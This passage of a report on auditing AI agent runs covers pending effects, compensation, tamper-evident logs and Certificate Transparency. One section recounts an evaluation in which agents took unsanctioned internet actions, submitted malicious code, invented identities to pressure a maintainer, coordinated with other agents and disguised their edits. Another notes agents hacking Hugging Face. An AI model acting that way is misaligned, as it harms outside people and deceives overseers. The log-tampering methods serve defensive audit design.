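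The largest gap is that reinforcement learning doesn't address dishonest labels. In a training environment, the researchers' own software usually sets the signals that mark an ending, and the learning algorithm treats them as true. The errors in these studies came from confusing two kinds of ending, and nobody gained by mislabelling one. But an operator facing a complaint might prefer "the agent finished" to "we stopped it", and the update rule can't detect a false label or a later change to a correct one.

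## When have an agent's actions finished taking effect?

An auditor can learn from an accurate stop label why the agent sent no more requests, but not what happened to the requests it had already sent. After the agent stops, its changes may still be in a database queue, its payments may still be processing at a bank, and a background program it started may still be running. An access key it created may keep working for months. Any of these can change the result after the harness has logged the end of the run.

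### From a request to a confirmed effect

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry out digital work, distinguishes an attempted action, which the agent has issued, from an accepted call, which the receiving system has acknowledged. It also distinguishes a committed effect, which shows in the target system, from a verified effect, which someone has also checked against the task's requirements. In the refund case, the agent might send a request at 14:08 and get an acknowledgement a second later. The bank pays the customer on day two, and the retailer then compares the payment with the order. A log that ends at 14:20 on the first day can cover only the request and the acknowledgement.

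Some requests never take effect. *AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) describes a test in which an agent acting for a user called alice tried to close a support ticket but named the wrong person as its resolver. The system refused, and nothing changed. The agent then named alice, and the request succeeded. A reader who counted every request as a completed action would report two changes, one of them unauthorised, when only one authorised change took place. The refused attempt would not be visible from the final state alone.

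### Idle agents and messages in transit

Computer scientists met the same problem in distributed computations, where several processes exchange messages. Mittal, Venkatesan and Peri define such a computation as terminated when all processes are passive and all channels between them are empty. The channels matter because a message in transit can set an idle process to work again. Similarly, the refund agent is idle at 14:20, but 40 requests are still moving through the payment system.

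In *Termination detection for diffusing computations* (1980), Dijkstra and Scholten showed how the process that starts a job can learn that the whole job is over. That process may pass parts of the job to other processes, which may do the same. Every message must eventually get exactly one reply, and each process counts how many of its own messages still await one. A process may answer most incoming messages at any time, but it must hold back its reply to the message that first set it to work until it has answered all the others and its own count is zero. Dijkstra and Scholten proved that, under these rules, the starting process always reports completion once no work remains anywhere, and never earlier.

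The proof assumes that every process follows the rule. If the payment service replied to each request only after getting the bank's response, the refund agent would know that the refunds had settled once it had all 40 replies. But if the service acknowledges each request immediately, the agent has all 40 replies by 14:20 while every refund is still pending.

Evidence collected from several systems can also mislead an auditor, because it rarely describes the same instant. Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), compare the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds in several shots that can't all be taken at once. If an auditor reads the retailer's balance before a $50 refund leaves and the customer's balance after it arrives, the $50 appears in both. If the auditor reads both balances while the money is in transit, it appears in neither.

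Chandy and Lamport's algorithm avoids these errors by having each process send a marker right after recording its own state, so the receiver can tell which messages were in transit at the time of the snapshot. Banks don't send such markers to auditors, but an auditor can get much of the same benefit by matching each refund's ID across the two sets of files.

The same paper calls a property stable if it stays true once it becomes true. "No refunds are pending" is not stable, because the retailer can send another tomorrow. Chandy and Lamport deal with repeated work by numbering its phases, since a claim that a particular phase has ended stays true after the next one begins. An operator can likewise name the run in the claim. "The 40 refunds requested on day one have all been paid or rejected" stays true even if the retailer resends three of them on day four.

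### Undoing steps that have already taken effect

In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) address database jobs that run so long they delay shorter ones. They split each long job into a sequence of smaller transactions that take effect one at a time. If the job fails partway, the system runs compensating transactions to amend what the completed steps did. Other users can see each step's effects as soon as it commits, so compensation does not restore the world to its earlier state.

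Suppose the retailer's rule was that either all 40 customers get a refund or none do. After three refunds were rejected, it would have to charge the other 37 customers again, and they might already have spent the money. Those charges could fail too. Compensation therefore creates new pending effects, and the record needs to include both the original refunds and the charges that reversed them.

Several recent systems apply sagas to agents. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM as generating compensating actions when it builds a workflow and running them in reverse order after a failure. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) splits compensation into finding the operation that reverses each tool call and finding that operation's inputs. A refund, for example, would need the charge and the customer's payment details.

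*Cordon* (2026) describes a system that reduces the need for compensation by holding back an agent's external effects, such as payments and messages, until it has checked them against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policy. If the check fails, the system discards the held effects and restores local files and data to their earlier state. This could stop a duplicate refund before it is sent. Once a payment has been sent, the system can only audit it or compensate for it, and the wait for the bank begins. The system also keeps enough evidence to tell committed, aborted, pending and compensated effects apart after a crash, which helps an auditor more than a single "done" status would.

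### Wait, cancel, bound or leave open

Casheekar and Tangirala propose that an evaluator scoring an agent should assign a final label of success or failure only after dealing with every way a later event could change the claimed outcome. The evaluator can wait until the service reports a final result, cancel the operation and confirm that it can no longer take effect, or show that every remaining possibility leads to the same label. If none of these works, the evaluator should report the outcome as unresolved.

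Whether an evaluator waits for pending writes or cancels them can decide the result. In one replay of delayed writes, 50 trials had no delay and 150 had built-in delays of 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Scoring at the endpoint gave 50 successes out of 200, while waiting for each write to finish gave 200. Cancelling the pending writes gave 50 again, because the evaluator confirmed 150 cancellations and scored them as failures. The tool calls were identical throughout, so the differences came from the scoring policy alone.

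Waiting and cancelling also have consequences outside the evaluation. If an agent has sent money to a fraudster, waiting to see whether the payment clears could lose the money. Cancelling it protects the money, but then nobody learns whether the payment would have cleared. Casheekar and Tangirala therefore argue that safety needs controls separate from the rule for labels.

Bounding can settle a claim before every effect has finished. Suppose that by noon on day two the bank has permanently paid 20 refunds and rejected 3, with 17 still pending. The final number of customers repaid will be between 20 and 37. It is already certain that the run repaid at least 20 customers and will not repay all 40, but whether it will repay at least 30 is unresolved.

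Gao applied the same arithmetic to 192 simulated retail runs in which agents handled product returns. With full evidence, 187 runs met the return requirements, a success rate of 97.4%. Gao then hid the evidence for 96 of the runs. Of the other 96, 92 were successes, so the overall rate had to lie between 47.9%, if every hidden run had failed, and 97.9%, if every hidden run had succeeded. This wide range includes the actual rate. When Gao hid required information from all 192 runs, a checker that didn't account for the missing information marked every run as a failure.

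Gao's figures also depend on exactly what is claimed. The return requirements covered the order's status, the items and the refund method, but not whether any money reached the customer, so a run could meet all of them even if the customer never received the refund.

### When one run changes the next

A run can affect later runs as well as its own result. Casheekar and Tangirala therefore set a second condition, cross-unit separation, which holds when one run cannot change another's relevant starting conditions or outcome. Without it, an evaluator who counts two runs as separate trials may count one success or failure twice.

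They tested this with pairs of runs. Run A asked a service for a write, which was delayed in 150 of the 200 pairs, and run B then started a fresh task on the same service. Run B counted as a success if the service still held B's own starting value when the evaluator scored it. Run A's write changed that value in all 150 pairs with a delay and in none of the others. When the two runs stored their values under separate names, A's write changed B's value in none of 200 pairs. It also changed none when the evaluator waited for A's write to finish, reset the service and checked the reset before starting B. The order of these steps matters because a pending write can undo a reset.

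Finality and separation can fail independently. An evaluator who waits for run A's write to finish learns A's result, but run B may still start with the value A changed. Separate storage protects B from that change even while A's result is unknown. If the evaluator can't separate the runs, Casheekar and Tangirala recommend modelling the connection between them or counting connected runs as one unit. In their replay, counting this way turned 400 runs into 200 pairs.

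The error would affect measures that assume independent attempts. τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, estimates the probability that an agent succeeds in every one of several independent trials. If the first trial changes the conditions for the second, the result no longer estimates that probability.

In the refund case, a second run on the morning of day two might find 40 customers still without their money and send all 40 refunds again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state between sessions, lists duplicate effects as one of the failures that can occur when a system repeats actions after a restart.

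The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw material left by some runs reach others in a real evaluation. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and then invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

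One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, which later agents found and used. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its security alert, but what the agents had left on GitHub stayed there until the two organisations took it down together. An agent had also edited its earlier public activity to look harmless after someone challenged its code, so the public pages were a poor substitute for the transcripts AISI reviewed.

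AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions. The incident shows that this kind of carryover can happen in practice, but not how common it is or how much it distorts scores. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October, AISI had tightened agents' internet access and introduced monitoring during evaluations.

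### Unfinished work in ten benchmarks

Readers of published benchmark scores often can't tell whether the evaluators checked for unfinished work. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public papers and official documentation for ten benchmarks and found no explicit, complete rule on this in any of them. SWE-bench and AgentCanary had partial information. SWE-bench has a time limit for tests and a cleanup option, but no stated guarantee that leftover processes have stopped before scoring.

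The reviewers found no rule in their sources for six others: WebArena, WorkArena, OSWorld, TheAgentCompany, RE-Bench and Cybench. Agents in RE-Bench can start long computations in the background, and the public documents don't cover what happens to them when time runs out. The question did not apply to τ-bench and ToolSandbox, which model the relevant changes as ordinary function calls with no background work.

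Resets were better documented. Eight of the ten benchmarks had explicit rules for restoring or deliberately keeping state between runs, although only three had explicit evidence for counting runs separately. One person coded all the documents, nobody independently repeated the coding, and the researchers chose the benchmarks to cover different situations rather than to be representative. Private code may also contain safeguards that the public documents omit. The review is therefore evidence of poor documentation and doesn't show that any published score is wrong.

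### An open-effects record for one refund

Casheekar and Tangirala propose an open-effects record that tracks whatever the trajectory leaves unfinished. The evaluator adds an entry whenever an action starts something that may remain active, change later or affect another run. Each entry includes a handle, such as a job number or payment ID, so the evaluator can query the responsible system without relying on the agent's description. The evaluator updates the entry at the endpoint and after each later check.

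The table fills in their nine fields for one of the three refunds that the bank rejected.

| Field | At the endpoint (day one, 14:20) | After the final check (day two, 17:05) |
|---|---|---|
| Run and task | Day-one refund run, request 17 of 40 | Unchanged |
| Initiating event | Request logged at 14:08, with order number and amount | Unchanged |
| Resource and controller | Refund payment, controlled by the bank | Unchanged |
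| Observation handle | The bank's payment ID | Unchanged |
| Effect status | Pending | Terminal failure |
| Possible transition | Paid or rejected by the end of day two | None |
| Cross-run scope | A later run could send a duplicate | A later run could send a replacement |
| Verification | Bank's acknowledgement, 14:08 | Bank's rejection notice, checked at 17:05 |
| Analysis disposition | Unresolved | Effect closed |

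The retailer would need 40 such entries, all pending at the endpoint. By the final check, 37 refunds have succeeded and 3 have failed. If the manager then writes that the agent requested only 37, a reviewer can ask the bank about each of the 40 payment IDs.

An empty open-effects record doesn't prove that nothing is pending, because some effects may have gone unnoticed. Software wrapped around each tool can create entries automatically, and system monitors can find background processes that the agent never mentioned. The agent's own report may add useful entries, but the evaluator should check them against the relevant systems where possible.

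### Effects that never settle

*Always-On Agents* notes that payments, messages and deletions often can't literally be undone, because the agent doesn't own the systems they affect. Only 27 of the 435 works in that survey offered any way to roll back a change. An action that can't be undone can still have a settled outcome. Nobody can unsend an email, but the claim that the agent sent it becomes final on delivery. The claim that the email did no harm may never become final, because someone could act on it years later.

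Leaked credentials have similarly open-ended effects. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the security company HiddenLayer found credentials for several services and records of the agents' earlier runs in publicly accessible repositories. Revoking a credential blocks future use but doesn't retrieve data that somebody has already copied.

Some protection has to come before the agent acts. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions in advance by whether a later step can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all. An agent would need explicit permission for any action in the last category. The retailer, for example, might let its agent issue refunds freely but require approval before the agent deletes a customer's account.

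Other work stays open because the task itself continues. *Work Agents* gives the example of keeping a service within its operating limits for a quarter, which may take only a short run each week. The operator can still reach a final result for each week, as long as it covers only that week's performance.

An operator can make a final claim about open-ended effects by stating which period and systems the claim covers. Nothing that happens on day three can make "The bank had paid 37 refunds by 17:00 on day two" false, and a later complaint can go into a dated addition. The operator should choose the period before the run, because someone who chooses it afterwards can end it just before any bad news, much as Cruise's account of the crash ended at the first stop. The period also has to suit the task. For a refund through Stripe, a one-day period would usually end before anyone could tell whether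 the money had arrived.

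## How is a record frozen, and what does a closing entry add?

An operator who claims that the bank had paid 37 refunds by 17:00 on day two needs a record that nobody has altered since. Many designs for agent records link the entries as the harness writes them, because a single hash over the finished log can't show which entry someone edited and protects nothing while the agent is still running. Some also add a closing entry to mark where the record ends.

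### A chain of three refunds

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the refund agent's log has three entries. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters, but a real SHA-256 hash is usually written with 64.

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund $50 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Refund $80 | 7c1e | b94a |
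| 3 | Refund $20 | b94a | 2f06 |

The harness computes each entry's hash from its content and the previous hash. If the manager changes the second refund from $80 to $8, the hash of entry 2 becomes, say, e5d3. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, b94a, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch there. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose hash is 7c1e. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for authorising agents' actions that also numbers the entries, so its checker can tell a missing entry from an altered one.

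The manager can repair the break by writing e5d3 into entry 3. That changes entry 3's own hash to, say, 91bc. In a longer log, the manager would have to recompute every entry to the end. Anyone can run the hash function, and a computer can do this quickly. The rewritten chain passes every internal check. As *aiAuthZ* acknowledges, only an outside copy of the latest hash can expose a complete rewrite. An auditor who had noted 2f06 would see that the chain now ends in 91bc.

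### Changing the key after every entry

A secret key makes the log harder to rewrite. The harness can use the key to compute a tag for each entry, so a manager who lacks the key can't produce valid tags for edited entries. But the machine that writes the log needs the key, and someone who breaks into that machine can steal it.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a method that protects the entries written before a break-in. An earlier paper of theirs, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the details. Before the log starts, the logging machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. It then does four things for each entry:

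1. It adds the entry to the hash chain.
2. It uses the current key to compute a tag over the newest hash.
3. It hashes the current key to get the next one.
4. It erases the current key.

Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so an intruder who steals the key at 14:10 can work out every later key but no earlier one. The intruder can write false entries from then on, but changing a request from 14:05 would require a tag made with a key that the machine has already erased. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier entries forward integrity. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can recompute all the keys and check every tag.

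Schneier and Kelsey stress that no security measure can protect entries written after an intruder takes control, and that cryptography can only reveal deletions, not prevent them. Their method assumes that the logging machine can be trusted at the start, but an operator who controls the harness from the first entry could save every key. The method therefore protects the retailer from an intruder much better than it protects an auditor from the retailer.

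A missing check in the software can also defeat sealing. In *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, Dörre and Ottenhues examined journald, the logging system that almost all modern Linux distributions install by default. Journald can seal its log at regular intervals, changing the key each time. Its verification tool checked whether an old key had sealed newer entries, but not whether a new key had sealed older ones. An intruder could therefore invent past entries, seal them with the current key and pass verification. The flaw had existed since sealing was introduced in 2012, and the developers fixed it in a version released in December 2023.

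### Cutting off the end

If someone deletes entry 3 from the three-entry chain, the remaining chain still passes verification. Entry 2 still contains the correct hash of entry 1, and no later entry holds a hash of entry 3 that would reveal the deletion. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call this a truncation attack. It suits intruders, who want to delete the entries from just before they broke in.

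Truncation also works against a log that uses Schneier and Kelsey's changing keys while the log is still open. The remaining entries keep their valid tags, so the trusted machine can't detect that some are missing unless it has the expected number of entries. It won't have that number if the two machines are rarely in contact.

Ma and Tsudik replace the separate tags with one running tag for the whole log. For each new entry, the logging machine computes a tag, hashes it together with the running tag and keeps only the result. To pass off a log cut off after entry 2 as complete, an intruder would need the running tag from just after entry 2, which the machine has overwritten. Axoflow's *The secure-logging manual page* describes a similar protection in the logging program syslog-ng, an authentication code that covers the complete archive and is stored in a separate file.

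A running tag doesn't protect against someone restoring an old backup. If the manager saved the log and its tag at 14:10 and restores both on day three, they still match, although the log lacks everything that happened after 14:10.

Journald was also vulnerable to truncation. By default it sealed the log every 15 minutes, but it wrote no seal for a period without entries, so the verification tool couldn't distinguish an empty period from one that an intruder had deleted. Dörre and Ottenhues showed that an intruder could cut sealed periods off the end of the log and resume logging without the tool detecting it.

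They proposed marking the final block of every period and requiring such a block even when nothing had happened. The developers adopted a weaker version of the change in November 2023. It catches truncation in general, but if journald stopped during the last full period before the break-in, an intruder can still remove the messages written after the stop.

### What a closing entry states

A closing entry for the refund run might read "Run ended at 14:20. Agent declared the task complete. 42 entries, including this one." The 42 entries are the 40 requests, the agent's report and the closing entry. If the manager deletes the last three requests and everything after them, the remaining 37 entries still form a valid chain, but the log has no closing entry.

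In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine writes a final entry with a special type and a timestamp, then erases its last key. Someone who takes over the machine later can't write a valid closing entry at an earlier point in the log, because the machine no longer holds a key that could make one. Ma and Tsudik also end the log this way. They explain that without an explicit closing step, a reader can't tell whether the log ended normally or an attacker stopped it.

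Neither of these closing entries has to include a count of entries. Ma and Tsudik describe an earlier scheme by Bellare and Yee that ended each time period with an entry giving the number of entries in it, and they considered that scheme also vulnerable to truncation. A count helps only if the entry containing it survives, so a reader has to know to expect that entry.

A record also needs a fixed beginning, or someone could delete the whole log and claim it never existed. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine registers each new log with the trusted machine. If no valid confirmation arrives in time, the logging machine writes an entry that gives the reason and closes the log as abnormal. An intruder then can't explain a missing log by saying the confirmation never came.

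A missing closing entry gives an auditor reason to ask the bank or another outside source whether anything happened after the last surviving entry. It doesn't prove tampering, since the harness may have crashed.

If the harness uses a plain hash chain, the manager could remove three requests, recompute the chain, and add a new closing entry that gives the total as 39. The altered log would still be internally consistent. A copy of the original closing entry's hash, sent to an outside auditor at 14:20, would expose the substitution. If the auditor also has the text of that entry, the original count shows how many entries are missing.

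The closing entry is still necessary when an outside party holds a hash of the log. Suppose an auditor received a hash at 14:10 and nothing afterwards. That hash would match a log that someone had cut off at 14:10, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the run had continued. The hash of a closing entry covers a statement that the run was over. Even then, the log can't show events it never recorded, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out.

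### A draft standard with an optional close

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, March 2026) proposes a standard format for agent logs that defines how a session closes. Sharif submitted it as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF has not adopted it as a standard.

Under the March version, a session "should" end with a close record, and in IETF wording "should" allows exceptions. Any close record must include a session hash computed from the hashes of all the earlier records. It should also give the number of records and the session's duration. An optional field gives what triggered the ending. Sharif recommends storing the session hash in a separate append-only system.

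If an agent stops without writing a close record, the draft calls the session orphaned. A monitoring system should then add a substitute close record that marks the session as a failure and gives crash recovery as the trigger. This is useful after a real crash, but if the manager deletes the last few records before the monitoring system checks the log, the substitute record would make the shortened log look like the result of a crash.

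Another gap is that the session hash covers every record before the close record but not the close record itself. If a manager stopped the agent and later changed the trigger from "manual" to "error_recovery", the session hash held outside would still match. One of the draft's optional signatures could expose the change, provided the manager didn't have the signing key. Depositing a hash of the entire close record would be a simpler safeguard.

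Sharif's August 2026 revision of the draft keeps a section on closing a session and adds rules about when to write a record. An agent in a system that the EU AI Act classifies as high-risk must record its authorisation to act before it changes anything outside itself. If such an agent crashed while sending a refund request, the log would still show that it had been about to send it.

### Testing each layer separately

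In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested how much each layer of protection contributes. They built a recorder in about 1,500 lines of Python and compared five versions, each adding one layer to the one before.

The simplest version writes a plain log. The second gives every event a fixed structure, with fields for the proposed action, the policy checks, any human approval, what ran and what changed. Other fields identify the information and code the agent used and any agent that delegated the task. The remaining versions add a hash chain, then batches, then anchoring.

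In the batched version, the recorder combines the hashes of each batch of 100 events into a Merkle tree, a structure that reduces many hashes to one. It then hashes that result together with the previous batch's final hash, so the batches form a chain too. The last version also publishes each batch's 32-byte hash on a public blockchain, but none of the events' content.

The researchers generated a log of 10,000 artificial events and tampered with it at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the end. They edited, deleted and reordered events, and created conflicting histories. The table shows the share of attacks that each version detected and the overhead it added.

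| Version | Edits | Deletions | Reordering | Conflicting histories | Median time per event (microseconds) | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 | 272 |
| With structured events | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 | 476 |
| With hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 | 477 |
| With batches | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 | 512 |
| With anchoring | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 | 512 |

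The hash chain caught edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions but missed them at the final event, because no event follows it. The 90% detection rate therefore depends on which positions the researchers tested. Random tampering would rarely hit the last event, but someone who wants to hide how a run ended would target it.

Batching closed this gap because the last sealed batch already included the final event's hash. This worked partly because 10,000 events divide evenly into batches of 100. The refund log has only 42 entries, too few to fill a batch of that size, so the harness would have to seal a partly filled batch at the end of the run. A natural time to do this is when it writes the closing entry.

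The checker also needs batch hashes that the attacker can't replace. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that if an intruder takes over the machine and cuts off the end of the log, only copies held elsewhere can reveal the missing entries.

An operator creates a conflicting history by keeping two logs that begin the same way and then differ. The retailer could show the bank a log with 40 requests and show a regulator one with 37. Each log would pass every internal check. The researchers anchored one history, produced a second with a separate recorder, and compared the second with the published hashes. Every batch from the altered part failed to match, at all ten positions.

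None of the versions raised a false alarm. The full system took about 27 microseconds longer per event than plain logging, a negligible delay for an agent. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder prepared a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch. A deployed system could submit these transactions in the background.

The structured fields exposed no tampering, but they made the log easier to search. In a simulated incident, a keyword search of the plain log for a particular safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the structured fields returned only the relevant entry. The researchers had designed both the incident and the search, so the improvement could be smaller in a real investigation.

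The researchers ran the tampering tests once, on a fixed sequence of artificial events. They also replayed five real runs by a coding agent, totaling 38 events, but only to measure how much time the recorder added. The results are better evidence for the reasoning about which layer catches which attack than for how the recorder would perform in a working business.

The study didn't test anchoring against cheaper ways of involving an outsider, such as a timestamping service. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They think a public blockchain is justified when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral record-keeper.

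### Every step, every batch or only at the end

An intruder can still rewrite recent events until an outside hash covers them, so the time between outside copies matters. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing charge for 100 anchoring transactions on a test network. They used this to project the cost of anchoring 100,000 events on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and on a cheaper network built on top of it. The table's first row extends their arithmetic to anchoring after every event, and the last row extends it to anchoring only once.

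| When the recorder anchors | Number of anchors | Longest exposure at one event per second | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every event | 100,000 | 1 second | $688,500 | $229.50 |
| Every 10 events | 10,000 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| Every 100 events | 1,000 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| Every 1,000 events | 100 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |
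| Only at the end | 1 | About 28 hours | $6.89 | Less than 1 cent |

These costs assume fixed fees and a price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency, so they will change with the market. The exposure times are also approximate, because a blockchain takes time to accept each transaction. On the cheaper network, reducing the batch size from 1,000 events to 100 adds about $2 and cuts the exposure from 17 minutes to 100 seconds, which seems well worth the money for an agent that handles payments.

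Many agents act less than once a second, or in bursts. The refund agent sends a request about every 30 seconds, so a batch of ten would leave up to five minutes of the record exposed, and a batch of 100 would not fill before the run ended. Ma and Tsudik allow the logging key to change after a set time, a set number of entries or a combination of the two. An operator could apply the same rule to outside copies, for example by sending one after 100 events or one minute, whichever comes first.

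Every step can be protected without a blockchain transaction for each one. Schneier and Kelsey note that if the logging machine has a fast and reliable connection to a trusted machine, it can send each entry there as it writes it. They designed their method for machines that lack such a connection. They think how often these machines should contact the trusted one depends on how often the operator expects a break-in.

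Freezing the record only at the end gives an auditor one complete package. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that gathers a whole agent session into a single package, signs it, adds a trusted timestamp and enters it in an append-only log. The package holds the model calls, the tool calls and details of the software environment. In the paper's tests, verification rejected all three kinds of tampering. But, as with any signature, whoever holds the key can sign false content, and a crash may prevent the harness from sealing the record.

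An operator can combine the three schedules. Hashing each entry and changing the key takes little time and protects earlier entries from a later intruder, even between outside copies. Regular outside copies limit how much of the end of the record an intruder can cut off unnoticed. A last copy, sent as soon as the harness writes the closing entry, covers the entries added since the previous copy.

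The operator could still delay a copy to gain time for editing. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that an outside party monitor how regularly the copies arrive. If the retailer had agreed to deposit the closing entry's hash within a minute of the run's end, an auditor who knew the run had stopped at 14:20 could ask at 14:22 why the hash had not arrived.

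## What have public transparency logs caught and missed?

An outside copy of a hash exposes a changed record only if somebody compares the two. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, has been a large-scale test of whether people do. Its logs helped show that a major company had understated its own mistakes. But they also held twelve wrongly issued certificates, the oldest for more than 18 months, before the affected company acted.

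### A certificate the owner never requested

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a file that links the site's domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers trust hundreds of authorities, and any of them can normally issue a certificate for any domain. If one of them gives a criminal a certificate for the bank's domain, the criminal can impersonate the bank to people whose traffic they can intercept. The bank may never find out, because the false certificate doesn't pass through its systems.

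In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. That attack motivated the creation of Certificate Transparency, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). The logs give a domain's owner a chance to find a bad certificate, but they don't prevent an authority from issuing one. The owner has to be involved because they are the one who can tell a genuine certificate from a fraudulent one, as Dahlberg and Pulls point out in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017).

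Before issuing a certificate, an authority usually sends a preliminary version to at least two logs. Each log returns a signed receipt that commits the log to adding the certificate within a set time, typically 24 hours. The authority includes these receipts in the final certificate, and the major browsers reject certificates that lack them. Programs called monitors download the new entries and alert domain owners to certificates for their domains. Because of the permitted delay, a criminal could use a false certificate for up to a day before any monitor could detect it.

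### Eight entries and three hashes

A log can hold tens of millions of certificates, so downloading all of them to check one would be impractical. Logs avoid this with a Merkle tree. In a log of eight certificates, the software hashes each certificate, then hashes neighbouring results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | H(1–8) |
| Halves | H(1–4), H(5–8) |
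| Pairs | H(1–2), H(3–4), H(5–6), H(7–8) |
| Single certificates | H(1), H(2), H(3), H(4), H(5), H(6), H(7), H(8) |

To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: H(4), H(1–2) and H(5–8). An auditor who has the certificate can then rebuild the root:

1. Hash certificate 3 to get H(3), and combine it with H(4) to get H(3–4).
2. Combine H(1–2) with H(3–4) to get H(1–4).
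3. Combine H(1–4) with H(5–8) to get H(1–8).

If the result matches the log's root, this inclusion proof shows that the certificate is in the tree. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of 65 million certificates needs at most 26 hashes.

The operator regularly publishes a signed tree head containing the root, the number of entries and the time. Anyone who keeps an old tree head can later ask for a consistency proof, which shows that the log has only added entries since then. Suppose an auditor kept H(1–4), the root from when the log had four certificates. The log now has eight, so the operator supplies H(5–8) and the auditor combines the two hashes. If the result matches the new root, the first four certificates are unchanged. Other log sizes can require a few more hashes.

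### Two versions of the same log

These proofs don't guarantee that everyone sees the same log. A dishonest operator could show its victim a version with a false certificate and show monitors a version without it, as with the retailer's two refund logs. This is called a split view.

People can expose a split view by comparing tree heads, a practice called gossip. Two signed tree heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the operator signed two versions of the log. But *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) found no gossip system in wide use. It proposed that routers copy the tree heads that pass through them, so that other machines could later request proof from the log that the copies were consistent. The log's operator wouldn't know which of the machines requesting proofs had seen which version.

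Other designs involve a second organisation from the start. Hof and Carle (2017), in *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, built a log for Linux software updates that submits its root to a log run by another organisation. They also describe an earlier system in which independent servers, called witnesses, check each software release and sign it together. Readers who require signatures from several witnesses are harder to deceive with a version shown only to them.

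### Proving who hid a certificate

Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, used an automated prover to study when a false certificate leaves enough evidence to blame those responsible. They assumed that the attacker can control the network but that nobody can break the hashes or signatures. They counted a system as accountable only if it identifies every responsible party and never blames an innocent one.

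They proved that ordinary Certificate Transparency meets this standard for certificate authorities if the logs and the monitor are honest and the monitor knows which certificates are genuine. The proof fails without honest logs. An authority can issue a false certificate, a browser can accept it because it carries valid receipts, and the log can omit it from the version the monitor downloads, so the monitor has no reason to raise an alarm.

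Chrome partly remedies this by letting users opt in to sending Google a random selection of the certificates and receipts their browsers encounter. Google's monitor then checks whether the logs include them. A valid receipt without a matching entry after the deadline is evidence against the log, and the certificate itself is evidence against the authority. Treitz and Künnemann proved that this makes the log and the authority accountable even if neither is honest, provided the monitor is honest and knows which certificates are genuine.

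That guarantee covers only the certificates that Chrome checks. If Chrome checks each one with probability *p*, and an attacker shows *n* false certificates to participating browsers, the chance that Chrome checks at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an assumed rate of 1%, Chrome has a 63% chance of checking at least one of 100 false certificates, but a 1% chance of checking a certificate used once against a single person.

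Gossip is less useful for finding the culprit. A monitor can compare tree heads to prove that something in a log was hidden. But a tree head doesn't contain the missing certificate, so the monitor can't tell whether the certificate was false or whether a certificate authority was at fault.

In practice, users still have to trust the logs most of the time. Treitz and Künnemann found receipt auditing only in Chrome, and they knew of no browser that checks for itself whether a log includes a certificate. Browsers accept receipts from seven or eight log operators and usually require receipts from two of them. An attacker who controlled any two operators could use their receipts for a false certificate, so users have to trust that no more than one operator would collude.

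A monitor can fail too, by receiving a false certificate and ignoring it. Treitz and Künnemann showed that signed receipts from the monitor could make it accountable as well, though they offer this as a demonstration, not a worked-out proposal.

### Symantec's changing count

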